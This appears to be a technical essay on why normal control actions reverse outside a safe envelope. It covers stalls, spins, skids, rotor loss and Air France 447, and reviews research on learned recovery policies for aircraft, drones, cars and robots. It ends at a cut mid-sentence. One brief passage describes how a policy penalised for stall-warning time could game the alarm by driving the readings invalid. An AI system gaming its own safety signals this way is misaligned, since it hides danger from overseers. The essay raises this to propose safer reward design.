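A wing's lift rises with its angle of attack until the wing stalls, then falls as air separates from the upper surface. The lift coefficient measures how much lift the wing produces at a given speed and air density. In a simplified wing, it might rise by 0.1 per degree to a peak of 1.5 at 15 degrees, then fall by 0.05 per degree.

The habit that causes trouble is to raise the nose whenever the aircraft sinks. As a control rule, it says to increase the angle of attack whenever lift is short:

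α' = 10 × (C* − C),

where α is the angle of attack in degrees, C is the lift coefficient, C* is the coefficient needed for level flight, and 10 is the gain. Let C* be 1.2. The wing produces that much lift at two angles, 12 degrees and 21 degrees.

Near 12 degrees, an error of e degrees changes the lift coefficient by 0.1e. The rule gives e' = −10 × 0.1 × e = −e, so 37 per cent of the error is left after one second. Near 21 degrees, the same error changes the coefficient by −0.05e, which gives e' = +0.5e, so the error doubles every 1.4 seconds (ln 2 divided by 0.5).

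| Starting angle | Lift coefficient | Controller's first response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.00 | Raise the angle at 2° per second | Settles at 12° |
| 20° | 1.25 | Lower the angle at 0.5° per second | Settles at 12° |
| 22° | 1.15 | Raise the angle at 0.5° per second | Runs away: 23° after 1.4 s, 29° after 4.2 s |
| 25° | 1.00 | Raise the angle at 2° per second | Runs away |

The wing produces the same lift at angles of attack of 10 and 25 degrees, so a controller that measures only lift gives the same command at both, even though the command that is right at 10 degrees is disastrous at 25. *Stall Recovery Guidance Algorithms Based on Constrained Control Approaches*, by Stepanyan, Krishnakumar and colleagues, cites earlier work that found a similar ambiguity in aircraft dynamics near critical flight conditions, where the right control action is not unique, which makes regulation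 difficult or "nonintuitive".

In this example, the controller can still recover immediately after passing the peak. At 20 degrees the wing produces more lift than the aircraft needs, so the controller lowers the angle. But lift also depends on the square of speed. If the aircraft slows by 11 per cent, the required lift coefficient rises above 1.5, which the wing can't produce at any angle. The controller then keeps raising the angle, whatever it is to begin with. A high angle of attack also adds drag, which slows the aircraft further.

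The correct response to a stall is to lower the angle of attack. Going from 25 degrees to 15 raises the lift by half. Pilots lower it further, because at 15 degrees any disturbance could stall the wing again. At 8 degrees, the lift coefficient is only 0.8, so the aircraft has to fly about 22 per cent faster than at 15 degrees to support its weight. It gains much of that speed by descending, so even a successful recovery loses height at first.

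Stall training used to encourage pilots to resist losing height. According to Stepanyan and colleagues, the FAA's stall guidance dropped recovery profiles that emphasised losing as little height as possible and going straight to maximum thrust. The FAA reports numerous cases in which pilots put power and altitude ahead of reducing the angle of attack, and lost control.

Stepanyan and colleagues propose a display that shows pilots a safe flight path to follow. Their algorithm calculates the angle of attack that the current path would require and clamps it within safe limits. In normal flight, a magenta ball sits inside the symbol for the aircraft's path. When the required angle exceeds the limit, the ball separates from the symbol and marks a path that the aircraft can safely fly. A similar marker shows a lower altitude to aim for. The researchers tried these displays with pilots in a medium-fidelity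 simulator. The clamp is also useful for automatic controllers, because it stops a control rule from commanding angles at which the rule no longer works.

### Ailerons and spins

In a stall, using the ailerons can roll an aircraft the wrong way, for the same reason that the habit of raising the nose can make the stall worse. If the left wing drops, a pilot's reflex is to apply right aileron, which lowers the aileron on the left wing. The FAA explains that this increases the angle of attack at the left wingtip and can stall it more completely, so the aircraft rolls further left.

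The simplified wing roughly illustrates the effect if we treat the aileron as adding 2 degrees to the left wing's angle and subtracting 2 degrees from the right wing's. At 10 degrees, the lift coefficient becomes 1.2 on the left wing and 0.8 on the right, so the left wing rises. At 20 degrees, it becomes 1.15 on the left and 1.35 on the right, so the left wing drops.

The same curve helps explain why a spin continues. A wing moving down meets the air at a higher angle than one moving up. Below the stall angle, this gives the descending wing more lift, which slows the roll, but above the stall angle the wing loses lift and the roll continues. If the aircraft is also yawing (turning its nose to one side), it can settle into a spin, a steep corkscrew descent at a low and nearly constant airspeed. A typical light aircraft loses about 1,000 feet in the first turn and about half that in each later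 one.

To a pilot in a spin, the nose may appear to point at the ground while the view rotates. The reflex is to pull the nose up and roll against the rotation. The FAA's general procedure does neither:

1. Reduce power to idle, because power usually speeds up the rotation and can flatten the spin.
2. Centre the ailerons. Rolling with the spin can speed it up, while rolling against it can flatten the spin and may even make recovery impossible.
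3. Apply full rudder against the rotation, briskly. With slow, cautious movements, the aircraft may keep spinning indefinitely.
4. Push the elevator control forward at once, without waiting for the rotation to stop. This reduces the angle of attack.
5. Centre the rudder when the rotation stops, or it will make the aircraft yaw.
6. Pull out gently, to avoid another stall and another spin.

For spin recovery, the manufacturer's procedure again takes precedence, and aircraft differ widely. The FAA says the rudder is usually the most important control in a typical single-engine aircraft. But an instructor writing in Flight Training (2014), a magazine for student pilots, found that rudder alone barely slowed the rotation of a Cessna 152 and that the elevator mattered most. Letting go of the controls didn't stop the spin either.

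*Aerodynamic Principles*, a US Navy training text, explains that the F-14 and F-18 fighters don't have enough rudder power to stop the yaw quickly, so their pilots also have to deflect the ailerons, which pilots centre in the general procedure. In some aircraft, the pilot initially has to hold the stick forward or back to make the rudder more effective. A recovery policy trained on one aircraft could therefore learn a reversal that is wrong for another.

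Some spins may be unrecoverable. Under older US certification rules, many single-engine aircraft only had to recover from a spin of one turn or three seconds, whichever took longer. The FAA warns that such an aircraft is not assured of recovering from a fully developed spin if its manufacturer has prohibited spins.

### Skids and drifting

A tyre has a force curve much like the wing's. It produces sideways force when it points slightly away from its direction of travel, at an angle called the slip angle. The force rises with slip angle up to a peak, then levels off or falls as the tyre slides.

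If the front tyres slide in a bend, the car runs wide. Most drivers turn the wheel further, which increases the slip angle and may reduce the cornering force. Turning the wheel back a little and slowing gently lets the tyres grip again.

If the rear tyres slide instead, the car turns too much. In a left-hand bend, the tail swings out to the right and the nose turns further left. The correct response is to steer right, the way the tail is sliding, so that the front tyres push the nose right and slow the rotation. Drivers call this steering into the skid. It can look wrong because the road goes left, but many drivers do it naturally by pointing the front wheels where they want to go.

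Braking hard is a more dangerous reflex. A tyre has a limited total grip, which it has to share between braking and cornering. If the limit is 4,000 newtons and braking takes 3,800, the most sideways force available is

√(4,000² − 3,800²) ≈ 1,250 newtons.

Reducing the braking force to 2,000 newtons raises the available sideways force to about 3,460 newtons. Braking also shifts weight from the rear tyres to the front, reducing rear grip when it is most needed.

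The steering correction has to end by the time the rear tyres regain their grip, because front wheels that still point right can then throw the car into a skid in the other direction.

Automated drifting deliberately uses control inputs that would look wrong in ordinary driving. Engineers at Stanford University converted a DeLorean sports car to drift around a course without a driver. In a sustained drift, the rear tyres are already at the limit of their grip, so adding power leaves less sideways force at the back and lets the tail swing out further. The throttle therefore helps to steer the car, while the front wheels often point away from the bend. The drift is unstable, like a balanced broom, so the controller has to keep correcting it. This shows that software can control a vehicle well beyond the range of ordinary driving. However, a planned drift on a test course is easier than an unexpected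 skid on ice, where the remaining grip is unknown.

MIT News' *A step toward safe and reliable autopilots for flying* (2023) suggests that a learned controller could one day activate when a car skids on a snowy road. The researchers had tested their method only in simulation.

### Losing a rotor

A quadrotor that loses a rotor has to give up control of its heading. Two of its rotors turn clockwise and two anticlockwise, so their twisting effects on the body cancel. Number the rotors in order around the machine, with forces f₁ to f₄. Then

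lift = f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄

pitch torque is proportional to f₁ − f₃

roll torque is proportional to f₂ − f₄

yaw torque is proportional to f₁ + f₃ − f₂ − f₄.

A quadrotor that weighs 10 newtons hovers with 2.5 newtons of thrust from each rotor. If rotor 1 fails, the controller has to shut down rotor 3, which still works, to keep the pitch torque at zero. Rotors 2 and 4 then have to produce 5 newtons each. They turn in the same direction, so nothing cancels their yaw torque and the body starts to spin.

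A controller that tries to hold the heading would instead run rotor 3 at 5 newtons and the other two at 2.5. This balances the lift and yaw but leaves a pitch torque of 1 newton-metre if each rotor is 0.2 metres from the centre. With a moment of inertia (resistance to turning) of 0.01 kilogram square metres, a plausible value for a machine this size, the quadrotor would be upside down in about a quarter of a second.

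A quadrotor flying on two opposite rotors can still steer if its controller lets the body spin, even though the spin looks like a loss of control. A difference in force between the two rotors can tilt the machine about only one axis of its body. That axis turns as the body spins, so the controller can tilt the machine in any direction by timing the difference correctly. Researchers at ETH Zurich have flown quadrotors this way after the loss of one propeller and of two opposite propellers. The method needs spare power, since two rotors may have to produce twice their usual force. It also needs sensors that still work while the machine is spinning.

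In this case the controls still act in their usual direction, but the controller has fewer rotors than quantities to control, so it gives up heading, which the machine can most easily do without. A policy whose reward always penalises rotation would have learned to prioritise heading instead.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in a final report published in 2012.

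The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet, close to the upper limit of its envelope. By 2:10:05, ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a backup mode without the usual protections against stalling.

While the captain was on a break, one of the two co-pilots took the controls. He moved the stick from side to side to control the roll and pulled it back, raising the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and quickly lost speed. The other co-pilot asked him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. The speed shown on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds.

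At 2:10:51, a continuous stall warning began when the angle of attack was about 6 degrees. The co-pilot selected maximum thrust and kept making nose-up inputs. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, and its angle of attack rose to 16 degrees. Meanwhile, the movable horizontal tail surface had begun to move from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, and it stayed at 13 degrees until the end of the flight.

The stall warning stopped after 54 seconds, about when the captain returned, even though the stall had deepened. The angle of attack was above 40 degrees, and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The warning stopped because the measured airspeed had dropped below 60 knots, where the system treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid.

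When the co-pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the angle of attack fell, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. On at least two occasions he responded by mistakenly pulling up, and the warning stopped. The aircraft hit the water at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The aircraft left its envelope within the first minute, and the co-pilot pulled up throughout the 54 seconds when the warning worked. The BEA considers that it was probably too late to recover by the time the warning became intermittent. The intermittent warning was therefore not the main cause of the accident, though the BEA recommends considering a warning that stays active at any measured speed.

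The investigators also give reasons why pulling up could have seemed right:

- The co-pilot may have feared flying too fast. Pilots often associate the shaking of a high-altitude stall with excessive speed.
- Guidance bars on his display disappeared and returned, and at times they indicated a nose-up attitude.
- He may have remembered a pitch of 12.5 degrees from the stall-warning procedure for take-off, which was unsuitable at cruising altitude.
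- In its normal mode, the A330 prevents stalls automatically, and he may not have fully understood that this protection was gone.

The pilot's stall training was at low altitude, with warnings he expected. Other crews who got stall warnings after losing their speed readings had also tended to dismiss the warnings. The BEA therefore thinks that other crews could well fail to react too. These explanations are partly inference, because flight recorders show what a pilot did but not what he believed.

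### What learned controllers carry over

A policy trained on ordinary flight would learn from many examples in which raising the nose stops a descent. If all the data came from angles of attack between 2 and 12 degrees, they would not show that the effect reverses at higher angles. Many networks produce an output made of straight segments, which continues in a straight line far from the data. Other networks level off at a maximum command. Nothing makes either kind of extrapolation change sign at the angle where the wing stalls.

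In simulations, Crespo and colleagues found that a controller designed for normal flight can do worse than no active steering. They started NASA's model airliner in seven upsets. In the first test, they held the control surfaces at their settings for level flight and let an automatic throttle regulate speed. The aircraft recovered from the nose-up, nose-down and stall cases, but not from inverted flight, deep stall, spin or high sideslip, where air meets the aircraft from well to one side of its nose.

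The researchers then switched on their cruise controller with constant targets, and it failed in the same four cases. From inverted flight, it flew the simulated aircraft into the ground, whereas holding the surfaces still had lost too much height but avoided a crash. The researchers also measured how far the starting state could be from level flight, in a fixed mix of directions, and still allow a safe recovery. This margin was 42.1 with the surfaces held still and 35.9 with the controller on.

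The same controller recovered from all seven upsets when its targets changed with the aircraft's state, and its margin rose to 75.8. For example, if the aircraft was upside down, the new rule set a target of a fast roll toward upright. The more aggressive of the two blended controllers, using the same changing targets, had a margin of only 51.5 because it caused rapid oscillations. The controller that recovered from all seven upsets was conventional, but many learned policies also output targets for a lower-level controller to follow. For these policies, changing the targets outside the envelope may be enough, without replacing the lower-level controller.

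Reinforcement learning can discover reversals that recordings lack, but the reward has to cover a long enough period. Suppose a stalled aircraft falls at 50 metres per second if the policy holds the nose up, about as fast as Flight 447 fell. If the policy lowers the nose, the aircraft falls at 80 metres per second for five seconds and then flies level. Over the first five seconds, the aircraft loses 400 metres with the nose lowered and 250 metres with it held up. Lowering the nose loses less height only over periods longer than eight seconds.

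Most reinforcement learning multiplies later rewards by a discount factor at each step, rather than ignoring them after a sharp cut-off. With ten steps a second and a penalty proportional to the rate of descent, lowering the nose scores better than holding it up only if the factor is above about 0.981, so 0.99 is high enough. At 100 steps a second, a factor of 0.99 makes the policy hold the nose up, because a reward five seconds away counts for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one. A large penalty for crashing would help only if the crash came soon enough for the discounted penalty to change the policy's choice.

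MIT News describes a related conflict, in which the direct route to a goal is unsafe. Oswin So and Chuchu Fan trained a policy to fly a simulated jet through a narrow corridor to a target near the ground. They made safety a constraint instead of adding a safety penalty to the reward and searching for the right weight. They then rewrote the problem in epigraph form, which means looking for the lowest upper limit on the cost that still allows every constraint to hold. Their method was the only one in the comparison that stabilised every run safely. Using a constraint removes the need to balance two rewards, but the policy still has to learn the long-term consequences of its actions.

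Flight 447 also suggests a problem with using alarms in a reward. A policy penalised for every second of stall warning could learn to hold the angle of attack so high that the readings become invalid and the warning stops. A safer design would treat invalid readings as a separate condition and keep the alarm on until valid readings show that the stall is over.

### When the reversal is the mistake

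Many recoveries do not require reversing the usual action. The controller in the stall example returns from 20 degrees with its ordinary rule, and a pilot whose aircraft is banked but not stalled can roll level. Training a policy to reverse its usual action whenever a monitor raises an alarm would cause many new accidents, especially since most alarms can be false.

If the controller reverses its rule near 12 degrees, where the original rule works, the calculation shows the error growing at 1 per second, so it doubles every 0.7 seconds. That is twice as fast as the runaway the reversal is meant to prevent. Unnecessary control movements can also do physical damage, as in 2001, when the co-pilot of American Airlines Flight 587 broke off the aircraft's tail fin with large rudder movements it didn't need.

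Two states that need different responses can also look alike. In both a spin and a spiral dive, the nose points down and the aircraft turns, but the wings are stalled only in the spin. In a spiral dive the ailerons work normally, and the pilot should use them. The FAA's procedure is to reduce power, push forward slightly to relieve the load on the wings, roll level and then raise the nose gently, since the aircraft may be flying too fast for large control movements. The best clue is airspeed, which stays low in a spin but rises in a spiral dive. A recovery controller that had lost its airspeed readings, as Flight 447 did, would need another way to tell the two apart, such as a reliable measurement of angle of attack.

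A controller can sometimes avoid the diagnosis by choosing an action that works in both states. For example, the FAA recommends teaching the same technique for an approaching stall as for a full one. In the simplified example, a controller could aim directly for 8 degrees instead of adjusting the angle according to lift. It would then lower the angle from either 14 or 25 degrees without needing to know where the peak is. This works only while the elevator can still move the nose and the angle measurement is correct.

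## Training a separate recovery policy

Ordinary training data contain few examples of responses that work outside the envelope, so engineers can train a second policy whose only task is to return the system to the envelope. This policy takes control when a monitor raises an alarm.

The idea goes back at least to *Automated Aircraft Recovery via Reinforcement Learning* (Monaco, Ward and Barto, 1997). In simulation, a program learned to return a highly manoeuvrable aircraft from out-of-control states to straight and level flight as quickly as possible. It controlled only pitch. It also learned to avoid the ground and to keep the acceleration at the pilot's seat within a limit.

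The basic recipe is:

1. Choose a starting state just outside the original policy's feasible set.
2. Put the simulated system in that state and let the recovery policy act.
3. End the run when the system re-enters the feasible set, fails or runs out of time.
4. Reward a safe return, and update the recovery policy.
5. Once the policy returns reliably, choose starting states slightly further out.

Training starts near the edge of the safe envelope because the policy can't learn from a reward for returning until it has returned at least once by chance. Suppose a recovery takes ten correct choices in a row, each between two actions. A policy that chooses at random will succeed in about 1 run in 1,024. If it starts one step from safety, it succeeds in about half its runs. After it has learned that step, a start two steps away needs only one more lucky choice. Finding all ten steps this way takes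 about 20 runs on average, plus any extra runs the policy needs to learn each step.

The recovery policy should be rewarded for reaching the feasible set, because being within the limits isn't enough. In the one-dimensional example, a recovery policy that only had to keep x below 2 could hold the system at 0.8 indefinitely, and the original policy would then lose control as soon as it took over.

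### The ADAM quadcopter

*Assured Autonomy Using Dynamic Monitors and Simulation (ADAM DMS)* (Robertson and Manghwani, 2022) describes a complete system that uses this approach, built for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The system has a monitor, a switch and a learned recovery controller, and was tested on a simulated quadcopter. The quadcopter's built-in controller handles small disturbances, but a gust that hits one side can tip the aircraft so far that the controller never recovers it, even from a great height. A skilled human pilot often can, so many of these states are recoverable.

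To find the edge of the built-in controller's feasible set, the researchers tipped the quadcopter to roll and pitch angles between −40 and 40 degrees and recorded whether it recovered or crashed under that controller. They repeated this at wind speeds from 0 to 4 metres per second, but the wind made little difference because a quadcopter drifts with it. The method needs no formula for the feasible set, but the map covers only roll and pitch, two of the many variables that describe the quadcopter's state.

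A flying quadcopter can't read its position on that map directly, so the monitor works from sensor data. It is a small neural network that takes the acceleration along three axes and the rate of rotation about each, and predicts whether the built-in controller is going to crash the quadcopter. The researchers trained it on 10,000 readings from each wind speed and tested it on the rest, about 170,000 to 232,000 per wind speed. It was right 91.4 to 93.2 per cent of the time.

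In still air, 57 per cent of the readings came from crashes, so a monitor that always predicted a crash would have scored 57 per cent. Crashes would be far rarer in service, so at these error rates most alarms would be false. The researchers picked the training readings at random and don't say they kept each run's readings together. If readings from the same run ended up in both training and testing, the monitor may do worse on new disturbances than it did in testing.

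The recovery controller uses a form of Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each combination of state and action and picks the action with the highest value. A full table would be too large, since twelve state variables with ten intervals each would give a trillion states. ADAM therefore groups the states it has visited into clusters. It splits a cluster when two groups describe the recorded points more compactly than one, and merges clusters that it has split unnecessarily. This is meant to limit fine detail to places where the same action leads to different outcomes.

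Each training run began on the ground, because the built-in controller couldn't handle a quadcopter that appeared in mid-air with its rotors stopped. The quadcopter climbed to a set height, chosen to leave room for several failed attempts during one fall, and steadied itself. The program then tipped it into a red state next to a green one. The run succeeded if the quadcopter returned to a green state.

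Every run ended in a crash until the first success, which came after several days. Successes then became more frequent. Learning to recover from neighbouring states took much less time because it required only small changes to the policy. The whole process took weeks. The early recoveries involved a lot of flailing, but the later ones were efficient. Robertson and Manghwani report that the controller could eventually recover from any orientation if it had enough height, but they don't give a success rate or the number of test runs.

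The rotors can also run in reverse, so the quadcopter can fly stably upside down. If it is already almost inverted, stabilising that way is much faster than turning upright. The controller learned both manoeuvres, along with the time and height each one takes. A separate planner chooses between them according to the height available. Near the ground, it tends to have the quadcopter stabilise upside down, climb, and turn upright only when there is room. The researchers kept this choice out of the training because they expected training to be extremely slow if the controller also had to learn to weigh risks.

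The switch must not return control to the built-in controller while the quadcopter is upside down. The recovery controller can keep the quadcopter stable in inverted flight, but this is outside the built-in controller's feasible set, so the quadcopter would quickly crash.

The researchers trained the recovery policy in a crude but fast simulator with no wind. They planned to continue its training in a more detailed simulator, but the project ended before they could claim success. They don't describe testing the policy on a real quadcopter.

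### Stopping a spin

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario*, Sayyed, Konar and Sinha (2026) trained a policy to recover a simulated F-18 fighter from a flat spin. In a flat spin, the aircraft spins with its nose near the horizon, and the elevator has little effect. The simulated aircraft was falling almost vertically at an angle of attack of about 71 degrees and yawing at about 84 degrees per second.

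The policy reads eight variables that describe the aircraft's motion, plus three target angles. It moves the elevator, ailerons and rudder, while the throttle stays fixed. It learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm:

1. Fly a batch of runs with the current policy, which chooses its actions partly at random.
2. Use a second network to estimate the future reward from each state, and calculate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected.
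3. Make the better actions more probable and the worse ones less probable.
4. Limit how far these probabilities can move in one update, so that a few lucky runs can't change the policy drastically.
5. Repeat with the new policy.

The reward has two phases. Let p, q and r be the rates of roll, pitch and yaw in radians per second. While the aircraft is rotating faster than 0.17 radians per second (about 10 degrees), the reward at each step is

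−(p² + q² + r²) − 0.3 × (|pq| + |qr| + |pr|).

The second part penalises rotation about several axes at once. At the start of the spin, the total is about −2.9 per step.

When the rotation has slowed enough, the main penalty becomes the square of the difference between the angle of attack and its target of about 17 degrees. Smaller penalties for rotation remain, and the policy earns bonuses for keeping the angle of attack, sideslip and bank within 1 degree of their targets. Changing the formula partway through the recovery sets a fixed order, slowing the rotation first and then correcting the angle of attack, instead of multiplying two rewards as in the jet-trainer study.

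Sayyed and colleagues also add a reward for progress at each step, a technique called potential-based reward shaping. They define a score, σ, that rises as the aircraft rotates more slowly and gets closer to the target angle of attack. The extra reward is

γ × σ(next state) − σ(current state),

where γ is the discount factor, 0.99. When these rewards are discounted and added up over a run, each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. In a long run, almost all that remains is −σ(starting state), which the policy can't change. The shaping can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

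A run also ends, with a penalty of 1,000, if the aircraft goes too far out of range. The penalty has to be large because a policy that kept spinning forever would receive a discounted total of about −2.9 / (1 − 0.99), or −290. If the penalty were only 100, ending the run immediately would score better than staying in the spin, and the policy might learn to do that.

The simulation runs at 100 steps a second. At that rate, a discount factor of 0.99 gave too little weight to later rewards in the earlier stall calculation. The same factor can work here because slowing the rotation brings a reward almost immediately. But since the reward doesn't include height, there is no reason to expect the policy to find the recovery that loses the least height.

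Training took 6,000 runs of up to 200 seconds, or up to 333 hours of simulated flight. In the test, the aircraft spun for 30 seconds before the policy took over at about 8,500 feet. The aircraft stopped rotating and reached its target angles after losing about 4,000 feet. The control surfaces moved rapidly back and forth throughout because the reward didn't penalise quick changes. Real actuators might not be able to follow commands that change so quickly.

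The abstract describes a comparison with a sliding-mode controller, a conventional design that drives the system toward a chosen relationship between its state variables and switches the controls sharply to keep it there. But the paper gives no results for that controller, so readers can't tell whether the policy recovered faster or lost less height. According to the abstract, the policy also works from starting states that weren't in its training, but the results cover only this one spin. The results show that the approach can work on a realistic aircraft model, but not that it improves on existing methods.

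### Switching on estimated risk

The ADAM and F-18 recoveries assume that the original controller is already fully developed. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) train a recovery policy alongside a task policy that is still learning, so that a robot can practise with fewer accidents.

The method starts from recordings that include failures, such as a robot hitting an obstacle under human supervision. A network called a safety critic learns from them to estimate the risk of taking action a in state s:

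Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here c is 1 if the state already breaks a safety limit and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and E is the average over what might happen next. Because of the discount factor γ, a failure certain to happen in n steps has a risk of γⁿ.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Train the safety critic and the recovery policy on the recordings.
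2. At each step, have the task policy propose an action.
3. If the estimated risk of that action is above a threshold, carry out the recovery policy's action instead.
4. Update all three networks from the result. The recovery policy learns to choose low-risk actions, and the task policy learns only to do its task.

The threshold and the discount factor determine how early the recovery policy takes over. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, it would take control 11 steps before an inevitable failure, because 0.9¹¹ (about 0.31) is above the threshold and 0.9¹² (about 0.28) is below it.

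When the recovery policy takes over, the task policy still learns from what happens next as if its own proposed action had caused it. Otherwise the task policy would never connect that action with its consequences and might keep proposing it, much as some networks did in Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiment.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared the method with five earlier ones on six simulated tasks. It did 2 to 20 times better than the next best on a measure that weighs successes against safety violations. It did 3 times better on a physical surgical robot that used camera images to avoid obstacles. The method doesn't need a model of how the robot moves, but it does need recorded failures. A critic trained on too few of them may underestimate the risk of an unfamiliar state, and the recovery policy would then not take over.

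### Correcting a policy only where it can recover

Recovery RL steers toward states with a low estimated risk. Recoverability policy editing, Guan and Li's method for autonomous driving, has a more specific target, the feasible set of the existing driving policy. Once it has that set, it calculates a number G for every state:

- G(s) = 1 if s is in the feasible set.
- G(s) = 0 if s is unsafe, meaning that the car has hit something or left the road.
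- Otherwise, G(s) = β × the highest G among the states that the car can reach in one step.

The factor β is slightly less than 1. The rule for G is a Bellman recursion, which defines each state's value in terms of the states that can follow it. Applying the rule repeatedly to every state converges to a single answer from any starting guess, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most β. If the fastest safe return takes n steps, G is βⁿ. The recoverable set is the set of states outside the feasible set where G is above zero.

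The table applies this to the one-dimensional example, with β = 0.99 and ten steps a second.

| x | Fastest return | G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | already there | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 steps | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 17 steps | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 40 steps | 0.67 |
| 1 or more | never | 0 |

The original policy stays frozen. A second network learns a correction, which the system adds to the original command only in recoverable states. Guan and Li prove that, if the feasible and recoverable sets are exact, the best correction returns the car as quickly as possible from every recoverable state. The car then stays safe as long as no disturbance pushes it outside these sets.

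The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning that the current state and the car's action determine the next state. In traffic, the state would have to contain enough information to predict what every other driver will do.

In practice, neural networks estimate both sets. The first network learns from simulated runs of limited length. If a run ends in a collision or leaves the road, every state before that point counts as infeasible; otherwise, every state counts as feasible. A state that would have led to a crash just after the run ended is therefore mislabeled as feasible. The correction switches on when the estimated feasibility falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and switches off when the feasibility rises above 0.9.

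During training, a recovery also counts as successful when the estimated feasibility passes 0.9. The correction could therefore learn to reach states that the first network wrongly rates as safe. The guarantee doesn't cover these errors, so the evidence for the practical version has to come from tests.

Guan and Li tested it on 1,708 simulated urban driving scenarios. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning that retrained the whole driving policy on the same unsafe scenarios.

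| Result | Original policy | With corrections | Fully retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios made safe, out of 244 | – | 117 | 111 |
| Safe scenarios made unsafe, out of 1,464 | – | 13 | 593 |
| Unsafe scenarios in total | 244 | 140 | 726 |

The reported 48 per cent reduction in safety incidents is the share of originally unsafe scenarios that became safe. Counting the 13 previously safe scenarios that became unsafe, the net reduction is about 43 per cent. Full retraining repaired almost as many scenarios, but it left the car unsafe in about three times as many scenarios as before retraining.

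In one scenario, the car approaches a red light while another vehicle enters its path from the side. The original policy brakes and the two collide. The corrections speed the car up slightly in three bursts of less than a second each, and the car gets through with about half a metre to spare. Removing either of the first two bursts causes a collision. But the other vehicle followed a recorded path and couldn't react to the car. The safety measure counts only collisions and leaving the drivable area, so a car that avoided a crash by running a red light would still count as safe.

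### What a new skill can break

As the 13 scenarios that became unsafe illustrate, a new recovery skill can take over in states the old policy handled well. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, studied this problem with two simulated humanoids that follow recorded movements while the experimenters push them. Each new skill is a short correction to the original controller's commands. Freezing the existing skills doesn't fully protect them, because the rule that starts a new skill can still interrupt an old one.

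Their procedure for adding a skill is:

1. Apply stronger and stronger pushes until the current controller fails, and record the runs in which it succeeds.
2. Search for a correction that recovers from the failure.
3. Fit a rule that decides when to start the correction. The rule has to accept the states where the correction worked and reject every state in the recorded successes.
4. Test the combined controller, and keep the new skill only if it recovers without being told when the push comes and reproduces every recorded success exactly.

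The third step protects the recorded successes because the controller repeats them exactly. At the first state of a recorded run, the rule rejects the new skill, so the controller gives the same command as before. The simulator is deterministic, so that command leads to the same next state, where the rule rejects the new skill again. This repeats until the end of the run.

The researchers used two movements for each humanoid and tried to add two skills for each movement. They tested each controller on 48 pushes not used in training. The last column shows the results with the same skills but without the protection for recorded successes.

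| Recoveries out of 48 | Original controller | With new skills | Without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First humanoid, movement A | 5 | 33 | 46 |
| First humanoid, movement B | 22 | 38 | 42 |
| Second humanoid, movement A | 20 | 33 | 35 |
| Second humanoid, movement B | 13 | 18 | 21 |
| Total | 60 | 122 | 144 |

The new skills recovered from 62 more of the 192 pushes, and the final controllers still handled every push that the originals could. These pushes differed from the failures found in the first step by at most two control steps in timing and 2 degrees in direction, so the result is good evidence only about similar pushes.

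Without the protection, the controllers recovered from 33 pushes that the protected ones couldn't handle, but failed on 11 that the protected ones could. They also failed in 8 of the 83 recorded successes and took a different path in 38 others. The protection therefore reduced the number of recoveries overall, but it is probably still worth using when engineers have already validated the old behaviour and would have to retest anything that changed.

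Li and colleagues tried to reduce this drawback by protecting only the recorded runs that a new skill would otherwise have changed. This made almost no difference, because the other runs had hardly restricted the rule.

Adding skills repeatedly was less reliable. In the main test of the second humanoid's first movement, the first new skill caused a failure in one case that the original controller could handle, and the second skill fixed it. The researchers had planned to allow no such failures, but they relaxed this rule after seeing the result. In two repeats of the test with different random searches, they could add only one skill each time. The procedure looks only for failures that the original controller also had, so it can't target those that a new skill has caused.

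The guarantee also depends on a simulator that produces the same result every time. On a real robot, no two runs are exactly alike, so even a repeat of a recorded success may pass through slightly different states that the rule doesn't reject.

### Testing from the states that matter

A recovery policy needs to perform well from the states in which it will actually receive control. Those states depend on the other policy's mistakes, so a recovery policy that does well from starting states its designers chose can still fail in use.

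*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) measured this with three simulated robots learning to walk. Whenever a robot's height or tilt left a chosen region, a fixed recovery policy took over and tried to return the robot to standing. The researchers had trained these recovery policies separately, from widely varied starting states. They then replayed each one from the states that a trained walking policy had driven the robot into.

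The recovery policy succeeded 97 to 100 per cent of the time on two robots, HalfCheetah and Go1, but only 70 to 91 per cent of the time on the third, a four-legged robot called Ant. Even at 90 per cent, the chance of surviving ten independent interventions would be only about 35 per cent. The success rates are rough because they come from one representative run per robot. The test needs few resources, and engineers can repeat it whenever they retrain the main policy, since retraining changes which states the recovery policy receives.

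A bad enough recovery policy can be worse than none. On another simulated walking robot, recovery policies that didn't meet the researchers' standard caused about three times as many falls as training without recovery, and the robot didn't learn its task. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a recovery policy's success rate before the robot begins training with it.

Their main contribution is a way for the walking policy to learn correctly while another policy keeps interrupting it. PPO assumes that the policy it is updating chose all the actions, so recovery actions distort the update. The probability of a run is a product of three kinds of factor: the walking policy's choices, the recovery policy's choices and the physics. Only the first kind depends on the numbers being trained, θ, so the correct direction for the update is

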